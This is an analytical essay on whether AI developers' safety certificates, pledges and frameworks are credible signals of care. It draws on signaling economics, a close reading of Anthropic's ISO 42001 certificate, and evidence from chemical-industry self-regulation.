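# Safety certifications and public commitments as signals of responsible AI development

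## How a company can signal that it is careful

The few companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models, sign pledges with governments and pay auditors to certify how they manage their work. In January 2025, for instance, Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such documents may well guide what happens inside a company. They also work as signals, meaning actions or statements from which outsiders infer something they cannot observe. Critics say many of them do more for a company's reputation than for safety. Economists have studied signaling since the 1970s, and their models help in judging when the critics are right.

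Outsiders cannot observe how careful a developer is. A hospital that buys access to a model does not know whether the developer tested it for months or for days, whether managers listened to an engineer who raised a concern, or whether a launch date cut the testing short. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares companies that exaggerate how intelligent their products are with companies that exaggerate their environmental record ("greenwashing"), and attributes both habits to the difficulty outsiders have in verifying technical claims.

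Several audiences look for signs that a company is careful. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes signals passing through a system of companies, individual workers, governments, universities and think tanks. Each audience has something to offer a company. Business customers and public agencies award contracts. Legislators can regulate lightly, or leave a subject to the companies altogether. Investors supply money, skilled engineers choose whom to work for, and the general public can give or withhold trust, which affects what everyone else does. These audiences probably do not look for the same signs. A purchasing officer may need only a certificate to attach to a form, while an engineer weighing two job offers can ask friends who work there.

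### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of when a signal is credible. In its model, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can buy education, which teaches nothing useful in the model, and y units cost a less productive applicant y but a more productive one only y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a more productive applicant will buy 1.5 units for 0.75 and keep 1.25, which is more than the 1 paid without education. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 and would keep only 0.5, so buys none. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive therefore proves correct, and so it persists.

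The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. Suppose being seen as careful is worth 6 to a company, in whatever units. If a signal costs a careful company 2 and a careless one 10, the careful company gains 4 by sending it and the careless one would lose 4. Only the careful company sends it, so customers can rely on it. If the costs are instead 1 and 1.5, both companies gain by sending the signal, and it no longer distinguishes them. The difference between the two companies' costs matters more than how high the costs are. If an audit costs every company 5, careless companies still gain by getting one, so passing it doesn't show that a company is careful.

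A signal can persist even when every company sends it and it no longer helps customers tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose half the companies are careful, and customers who see the signal everywhere cut the reward from 6 to 3. Companies that spend 1 or 1.5 to send it still gain, as long as customers treat any company without it as careless. Spence derived this case for education and concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

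Spence also notes that a signal can be informative about one ability but not another, because having more of the first may lower the signal's cost while having more of the second does not. For example, good record-keeping makes a management certificate cheaper to get, but a company with good records may not have safe models. He adds that signals must come in suitable amounts. If applicants in his model can buy only one or three units of education, one unit is too little to separate them and three cost too much even for the productive applicants. An industry could have the same problem if its only options were certificates that any company can get and drastic steps such as stopping development.

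Spence also distinguished signals from "indices", which are visible traits that their owner cannot change. A company's past is an index. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so employers rely instead on signals that take money or effort to acquire. The few large AI companies deal with the same customers and governments year after year, so their record should count for more than an applicant's does in Spence's model.

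### How far a signal should move belief

Real signals rarely separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a signal should change an outsider's belief. Suppose there are 200 companies, half careful and half careless, so an outsider starts with a 50% chance that any one of them is careful. If 95% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones hold a certificate, then 115 companies hold it, and 95 of those are careful. Seeing the certificate should raise the outsider's estimate to about 83%. If 90% of the careless companies hold it instead, 95 of the 185 holders are careful, and the estimate should rise only to about 51%.

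In that second case, lacking a certificate is stronger evidence than having one. Fifteen companies lack one, five careful and ten careless, so the probability that a company without one is careful should fall to 33%. Purchasing departments use common certificates in roughly this way, giving suppliers little credit for having one but questioning those that don't.

### Why a promise is different

A company has to pay for an audit before it gets a certificate, but making a promise costs almost nothing, and the company may lose nothing even if it later breaks it. A careless company can therefore make the same promise as a careful one. The promise is credible only if keeping it will still be worthwhile when it becomes inconvenient. A company guided by money alone will keep its word if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught.

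Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until outside testers finish, and a rival launches first. Releasing early would earn the company $40 million, but if the breach were discovered, cancelled contracts and penalties would cost it $100 million. The company would expect to gain from breaking its promise if the chance of detection were below 40%. At 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, which is less than the gain, while at 60% it is $60 million, which is more. If releasing early would earn more than $100 million, the company would gain from breaking its promise even if detection were certain.

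The last case is the troublesome one in a fast-growing industry. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study it for states, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it outweighs any penalty that seemed large when the promise was made. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or the same people come to want different things. Both difficulties apply to companies too, since the money at stake in a release rises with the models' abilities, and boards and chief executives get replaced. They apply less strongly, however, because customers and courts always constrain a company more than neighbours might constrain an overwhelmingly powerful state.

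AI companies make most of their promises about severe risks in safety frameworks, their published policies on testing models for dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In these commitments, a company promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability (a capability threshold). According to the same report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

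The weak point of public commitments is that the company making them controls their wording. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several AI governance arrangements, rates companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six dimensions and strained on the other two. According to the paper, companies revise these commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. In the example above, a company that rewrites its promise before acting against it may never breach it, and would then face some bad press instead of the $100 million loss.

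### Cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs, so there is no penalty for making a statement or for breaking it. They argue that such talk can still be informative. In their example, Sally knows her own ability, and an employer has one demanding job and one easy job to fill. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. If she would like to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can still convey some information.

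A company's statement that it takes safety seriously is weak evidence that it does, because every AI company wants outsiders to believe this, whether or not it is true. Some statements are more credible because the company and its audience have similar interests. A developer that warns a hospital about its model's errors in calculating doses has much the same interest as the hospital, since both suffer if a patient is harmed. The hospital can therefore reasonably believe the warning, even though it cost nothing to write.

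Actual corporate statements are harder to sort into costly signals and cheap talk than the theory suggests. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, classifies a signal as costly if a communications department cannot produce it alone, as with closing a coal boiler. It classifies publishing a net-zero pledge or endorsing a voluntary framework as costless. By that classification, nearly every AI safety pledge is cheap talk. But a pledge stops being cheap talk once somebody is ready to punish the company for breaking it, and readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether anybody is.

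### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through, and it distinguishes four kinds. Patell and Guest, who use the same scheme, sort the four kinds by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

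| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example in the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the chips in data centres |
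| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

The second row shows how Spence's condition can hold without anyone designing it. A testing facility costs every company the same to build, but the net cost is lower for a careful company because it wanted the facility anyway and will use it, while a careless company gets only the publicity.

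Patell and Guest are sceptical of sunk and installment costs in their own setting, because a state with bad intentions would willingly bear them for a larger gain later. They prefer reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that a state would recover by honouring its commitment and forfeit by breaking it. An AI company could post a bond on the same terms.

The CSET brief is written mainly for policymakers, but CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. That makes motives hard to judge from outside, even in the brief's own industry examples, such as Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Claude. A company loses the same revenue whether it holds a product back out of caution or because the product is not ready.

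### Safetywashing

Before safety became the main topic in this field, critics called empty signals "ethics-washing". Wagner (2018) used the term in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, arguing that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. One of Wagner's examples, which DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* reproduces, is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved while declining any responsibility for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, reported that people in technology policy increasingly equated "ethics" with companies' self-regulation and shallow appearances of good behaviour.

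*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes ethics-washing as ethics becoming a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The paper also counts words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles used "ethics" or a related form. In 2024, "ethics" appeared 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. These counts show what OpenAI prefers to talk about, but they can't show whether it acts accordingly.

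The term "safetywashing" spread in 2022 through online forums about AI risk. Modeled on "greenwashing," it means presenting work or credentials as safety when they do little to reduce risk. (One participant remembered hearing the word among AI ethics researchers as early as 2018.) Participants soon objected that the accusation is easy to make against anyone whose approach one dislikes. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers disagree about what making AI safe requires. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to prefer accusations that can be tested.

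In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants). They combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

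Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing. But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) had a weak negative correlation with capability, and more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back.

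In Spence's terms, a high TruthfulQA score was a signal that cost a careless company nothing extra. The company could train a larger model for commercial reasons, see the score rise, and report progress on safety. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one motive for reporting progress this way, and say it is strongest when a company faces public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Their figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, and other benchmarks have since come into use. A customer who wants fewer false answers may still value a truthful model, whether safety research or size produced the improvement, but should not take the score as evidence that the developer was careful.

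### Five questions for each case

Certificates, safety policies and pledges differ a good deal in form, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. What exactly does the company assert? A claim about how it organises its work is a different claim from one about how its models behave.
2. Who checks, and who pays and chooses the checker? Without a check from outside, the chance of detecting a breach may be close to zero.
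3. What would the signal cost a careless company? If the answer is "about the same as a careful one", most of the industry will end up sending it.
4. What does a breach cost, and can the company avoid that cost by rewriting the promise first?
5. What happened when keeping the commitment became expensive? A promise that has never stood in the way of a profitable release has not yet given outsiders much to go on.

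## Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025, calling it "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed four elements: policies for ethical, secure and accountable development, "rigorous testing and monitoring", measures to give users and others appropriate information, and established roles and oversight. Anthropic hoped the certificate would further assure partners and the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* repeated the point about commitment almost word for word, attributing it to Anthropic.

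The auditing firm Schellman issued the certificate. Its auditors examined how Anthropic organises its work, which is narrower than what the announcement suggests. How much of the announcement the certificate supports depends on what the standard requires.

### What the standard requires

ISO and IEC, two Geneva-based bodies that write international standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns roles and reviews its work, and not how safe its products are. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces it in full. The main requirements are in seven clauses:

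- **Clause 4 (context):** the company works out who has a stake in its AI and decides which of its activities the management system will cover.
- **Clause 5 (leadership):** top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Clause 6 (planning):** the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and decides what to do about them.
- **Clause 7 (support):** it provides money, competent staff and proper records.
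- **Clause 8 (operation):** it carries out the plans and keeps the results.
- **Clause 9 (evaluation):** it monitors the system, audits itself and has top managers review the findings.
- **Clause 10 (improvement):** it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

Clause 6 calls for an impact assessment and a risk assessment. The impact assessment covers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". The company considers the results in its risk assessment, where it compares each risk with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

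Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, under nine headings. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life of an AI system, from its first specification to the logs kept while it is in use. Other groups cover data, suppliers and information for users. Much of this is paperwork, as 25 of the 38 controls require the company to "document" something.

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. In *ISO 42001* (2025), Sigman, a manager at Schellman, lists compliance with them among the requirements for certification, but Annex A states that not all of them "are required to be used". The company lists the controls it considers necessary in a Statement of Applicability and justifies what it includes and leaves out. It can omit a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, and can add controls of its own.

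### A bioweapon risk, clause by clause

Suppose a lab is about to release a chat model with extensive knowledge of biology, and worries that someone will use it to make a weapon. Under clause 4, the lab includes its commercial chat service in the management system but leaves out an experimental model that only its own researchers use, so none of what follows applies to the experimental model.

Under clause 6, the lab must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the standard gives no figure. The lab's testers plan to send the model 1,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and its managers decide to accept no more than 20 useful answers. The impact assessment has to cover this danger because such misuse is foreseeable. In the first test the model gives 60 useful answers, so the lab trains it to refuse more often and adds a filter. The lab then checks its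 measures against Annex A and updates its Statement of Applicability. In a second test the model gives 15 useful answers. The standard requires "designated management" to accept the remaining risk, so a manager signs the approval and the lab releases the model.

An auditor can then check that the criteria exist, that the impact assessment covers biological misuse, that the lab ran its tests and kept the results, and that the right manager signed. If the lab had never considered biological misuse, or had released the model after the first test without approval, the auditor should record a "nonconformity", the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor could also object to a sloppy test, because the standard requires assessments that give consistent and valid results.

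The auditor does not have to send the model any requests, and the standard gives no basis for judging 20 useful answers to be too many. A second lab that accepts 200 could follow the same steps and get the same certificate. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

The first lab can also change its limit. Suppose its next model gives 35 useful answers just as a rival launches a competing product. If the managers raise the limit to 40, follow their procedure for planned changes and record their reasons, the release can still conform to the standard. An auditor might ask whether the new limit fits the AI policy, which the lab also wrote.

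Certifying the model itself would require somebody other than the lab to choose the test and the pass mark, run the test on a particular version of the model, and repeat it when the model changed. The 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi illustrates how this differs from auditing a company's management. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) recounts how the car stopped after a collision and then began to pull over with a pedestrian still underneath it. Investigators also found faults in how Cruise reported the incident. An audit of Cruise's management might have uncovered weak reporting procedures, but only tests of the car could have shown that it would lose track of a person beneath it.

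In the same paper, Surve and colleagues tried to measure the gap between conforming to the standard and managing risk well. They split clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of self-driving vehicles, which conformed on 89.9% of the items. They also scored how mature each practice was, for example whether staff monitored and improved it, and only 34.3% of the conforming items reached their "high assurance" category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures show that a company can pass with many immature practices, but because the operator is invented, they don't show how often real companies do.

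### How the audit works

Private firms, not ISO, audit companies, and a national accreditation body assesses those firms. In the United States, that body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). According to Sigman, an accreditation body reviews a firm's methods and the competence of its auditors, watches it perform an audit, and repeats the process every year. Unaccredited certificates also exist, and Sigman describes the confusion that followed when one organisation claimed to be certified before the final draft of the standard was out.

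The audit has two stages. In stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, auditors read the company's policies and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, which usually takes one to three weeks, they interview staff, watch the processes at work and collect evidence. The company must deal with any nonconformities before it gets the certificate, which is valid for three years. Auditors return every 12 months for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers a sample of the controls, and renewal requires a full audit. On this schedule, Anthropic's surveillance audits would fall around the start of 2026 and 2027, and its renewal around the start of 2028.

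The fee depends largely on how many days the auditors work. At an assumed rate of $2,500 a day, two auditors who spend two days on stage 1 and three working weeks on stage 2 would cost $85,000. The staff time needed to prepare may well cost the company more than the audit. A careful company can probably prepare more cheaply because it already has test results and records to show. But a careless company is unlikely to give up a contract worth millions to avoid these costs, so the price alone does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

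Anthropic obtained its certificate when this kind of audit was very new. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that ANAB opened its accreditation programme for ISO 42001 in January 2024. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it was the first firm to gain ANAB's accreditation. Anthropic announced its certificate less than four months later.

ISO/IEC 42006, the dedicated standard for firms that certify AI management systems, was published almost six months after Anthropic's announcement. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, gives the date as 7 July 2025. Until then, accreditation bodies relied on more general rules for firms that certify management systems of any kind. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) presents the new standard as an addition to those rules and explains that a new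 certification market needed specific criteria for auditors' competence. The topics ISO (2025) lists for the standard include technical competence, conflicts of interest and the calculation of audit time.

An outsider in January 2025 therefore could not infer from Schellman's accreditation that its auditors had met a published standard of competence in AI, though they may have been competent. This does not invalidate Anthropic's certificate, and Tesseract Academy stresses that the timing does not imply misconduct by anyone. A customer concerned about auditor competence could ask Anthropic whether the auditors at its later surveillance audits met the new requirements.

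### What the certificate covers

Each certificate applies only within a scope that the company defines, and some scopes are narrow. The certificate that LRQA (2025) issued to ANS Group, a British company, covers its use of Copilot, an AI tool it licenses from another firm, and related support, consulting and training for customers. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names three products: its AI platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. ANS, Salesforce and Anthropic all hold ISO 42001 certificates, although they do very different things with AI.

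Anthropic's announcement does not give the certificate's scope, but directs readers to the company's Trust Center, a website for compliance documents. Anthropic lists ISO 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), and deals with consumer products on a separate page. That suggests the certificate covers the commercial products, but the help page does not state the scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, describes the standard in general terms and does not give the scope either. People worried about severe risks most need to know whether the scope includes training new models and testing them before release, or only running the finished products.

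Even a full scope statement would not show which controls the company chose. The one-page ANS certificate cites version 8.0 of the company's Statement of Applicability without listing its contents. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere likewise identifies that company's statement by version and date.

Public registers do not help much. Tesseract Academy searched the register of Britain's national accreditation body and found no mention of ISO 42001, nine months after a British certifier announced that it had gained the body's accreditation for the standard. An international database of certificates does not let users list the certificates that a particular certifier has issued. Tesseract Academy therefore advises buyers to ask a supplier for the certificate number, the date the certifier gained accreditation for ISO 42001, and the Statement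 of Applicability or at least the list of excluded controls.

### Anthropic's claims and the standard

Some claims in the announcement follow closely from what the standard requires, while others go well beyond it.

| Claim in the announcement | Related requirement | How far a certificate supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and processes to ensure ethical, secure and accountable AI | A written AI policy and documented development processes | It is good evidence that the policies exist, but the company largely decides what counts as ethical |
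| "Rigorous testing and monitoring" | Documented tests, criteria for using them, and monitoring of systems in use | It is evidence of testing, but the standard sets no minimum difficulty or pass mark |
| Appropriate information for users and others | Information for users, and technical documents for each relevant group | Good support, though the company has wide discretion over what is appropriate |
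| Established roles and oversight | Assigned responsibilities, internal audits and management reviews | Strong support |
| "Strong commitment to AI safety" | Top managers' commitment to the management system | Weak support |

The claim about testing is the most likely to mislead. Anthropic wrote that testing and monitoring serve "to verify systems behave as intended", and a customer could easily conclude that Schellman had confirmed that the systems behave that way. The standard's guidance recommends evaluating a system against the company's criteria before release, but if the system falls short, it advises the company to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" and does not forbid release. Anthropic may well test its models rigorously, but the evidence for that has to come from the tests themselves.

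Clause 5 of ISO 42001 requires top managers to show commitment to the AI management system, so the certificate does not itself establish a commitment to safety. An optional annex lists safety among eleven objectives that a company can consider, along with maintainability and environmental impact. A company could therefore earn a certificate for an excellent system that mainly serves other objectives. Anthropic has made severe risks a priority, but it did so through its own policies before it was certified.

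Anthropic later used the certificate to support broader claims about its risk management. Its Transparency Hub summary of how it meets its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025) lists external certifications among its methods for dealing with "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks" and describes them as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Anthropic kept this wording in a later version of the page. The summary opens with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own framework for catastrophic risks, so readers may assume that auditors judged that policy sufficient. An ISO 42001 auditor can check whether a company follows its documented procedures, but the standard provides no basis for judging whether the company's danger thresholds are set correctly.

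### What buyers can infer

The transatlantic policy think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holding ISO 42001 certificates, and says the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. Like Anthropic, AWS got its certificate from Schellman, and it tells customers in similar language that the certificate gives them further assurance of its "commitment to responsible AI". A buyer choosing among these six therefore cannot use the certificate to tell which is the most careful. The certificate distinguished Anthropic better in January 2025, when few of its competitors had one. Even then, a company might have got certified early because it cared about risk, because its compliance staff were quick or because large customers had asked for it.

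The certificate was still uncommon a year later. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations worldwide to obtain one. The number will probably grow because, according to Sigman, Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers whose use of AI it considers high-risk. Sellers also promote the certificate. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes the competitive edge Schellman's clients can gain, and the software vendor Anaplan even tells customers that an audited system "actually proves" a company's commitments.

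There is still a good case for the certificate. Outside auditors see internal documents and speak to employees, which few customers can do. They also return every year. If a company has no process for assessing misuse, or has one that nobody follows, a competent auditor has a fair chance of finding out. A buyer who rejects the certificate because it isn't a safety test will often have to rely on the company's own claims.

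Purchasing departments also need a common baseline. Suppose 30 hospitals each want to review the same ten AI suppliers. Working separately, they would need 300 reviews, most of them by people with little knowledge of AI, whereas ten certification audits could cover the basic questions for everyone. Waiting for legislation is unattractive because, as CEPA points out, the European Union has postponed some of its most demanding rules and the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Meanwhile, a hospital can use the certificate to exclude suppliers with no AI management system and then look harder at the rest.

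The third argument is that going through the process can improve a company's conduct. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how a small company, StackAware, worked through the standard. It requires staff to opt out, as far as possible, of letting outside AI companies train on its data, and it pays for a version of ChatGPT that disables such training. For part of its copyright risk, StackAware relies on OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims, and it knowingly accepted a small remaining risk. Larger companies could benefit in other ways. One of the 38 controls is a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. In the bioweapon example, a manager who wanted to release the model with 35 useful answers would have to sign a document that a journalist or a court might later read.

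This third argument is probably weaker for Anthropic than for most companies. Anthropic says the certificate "builds on our existing work", so certification may have changed little there, while it could change a good deal at a firm that had never written down its AI risks. Most of the evidence on whether certified companies behave better comes from older certificates, for which companies also paid their auditors.

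### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a company can gain a "presumption of conformity" by following certain European standards, which means regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements those standards cover. ISO 42001 does not provide this presumption. In July 2026, according to CEPA, Europe's standards bodies published the first standard designed to provide it. That standard covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document quality control, and it will provide the presumption only once the European Commission formally recognises it.

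The two standards overlap, but the EU AI Act differs from both. Dhiman explains that the Act places duties on particular AI systems and the companies that sell or use them, whereas ISO 42001 covers an organisation's processes. A company can therefore hold the certificate and still sell a system that breaks the law, or comply fully without it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which matter more directly to Anthropic, have applied since August 2025.

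Companies can reuse much of the certificate's paperwork, including risk assessments, test records and technical documents, to meet these duties. Colorado's original AI law went further and let companies base a legal defence on the standard, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Sigman, whose firm sells the audits, tells prospective clients that certification does not guarantee compliance with other rules.

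## What certificates achieved in other industries

ISO 42001 is still new, so the best evidence on whether credentials change how companies behave comes from older schemes, mostly for pollution and industrial safety. Governments record toxic emissions and serious accidents at thousands of plants, so researchers can compare companies that hold a credential with companies that don't. But companies choose whether to join, which makes the results hard to interpret. If members pollute more than others, the scheme may have made them careless, or dirtier companies may have been more eager to join.

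### The chemical industry's code

The main American chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care code of conduct at the end of the 1980s. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. All members had to adopt the code, which contained over 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for falling short in the code's first decade.

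*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It took each plant's emissions from a federal register, weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, as were large and well-known companies. Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

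The evidence that the code slowed members' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed it up. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

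Economists call this pattern in the membership adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people or companies that outsiders least want to accept it. Suppose the paperwork for joining costs any company 1. A company with clean plants gains only 0.5 from membership, because neighbours and inspectors already leave it alone. A company with dirty plants gains 3, because it can point to the code when somebody sues or a tank leaks, so only the dirty company joins. If the association measured emissions and expelled polluters, the dirty company might have to spend 5 on new equipment to stay in, and joining would cost it more than it gained. The clean company would then have more reason to join, because membership would be evidence of clean plants.

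Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the code from differences in the kinds of companies that joined. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants has its own emissions. Their example in an earlier draft is Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey could lead Dow to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If emissions in Louisiana are higher when Dow joins for this reason, the code is a likely cause. This reasoning fails if a cleaner process developed for one plant spreads cheaply to the others.

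By this method, joining the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The sample covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all of them was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

The same two economists reached the opposite result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in their main estimate that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66. In a presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they report that members had more accidents than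 non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The smaller estimate seems more reliable, because the main one implies that members would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the non-members' rate.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by what each costs the company. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by emitting less of them.

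The code also protected the industry's reputation. Accidents at one chemical company had increasingly hurt the others before the association set up Responsible Care, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover shrank afterward. The criticism that credentials are more reputational than substantive therefore fits the evidence on pollution well, but it fits the evidence on accidents less well.

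### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox suggested that a code like this might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The association had introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not identify breaches of regulations. In 1998 a campaign group telephoned member plants and found only 25% willing and able to give information that the code required them to share (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). When the research on emissions made news in 2002, the industry answered that it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

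From 2005, members also had to have an outside firm certify their management systems and to renew the certificate every three years. This let researchers compare members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

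Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they are evidence against the idea that adding an outside auditor is enough. Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents, and that non-members may have caught up. For pollution, a likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, not emission levels.

The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for comparable non-members, so these numbers can't show whether the program made a difference. In the 1990s the whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half, and an association could have credited its code for that drop even though the code's members were lagging behind non-members.

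### ISO 14001

The closest precedent for Anthropic's certificate is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that ISO launched in 1996. It has the same general design as ISO 42001, and neither requires a particular level of performance. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

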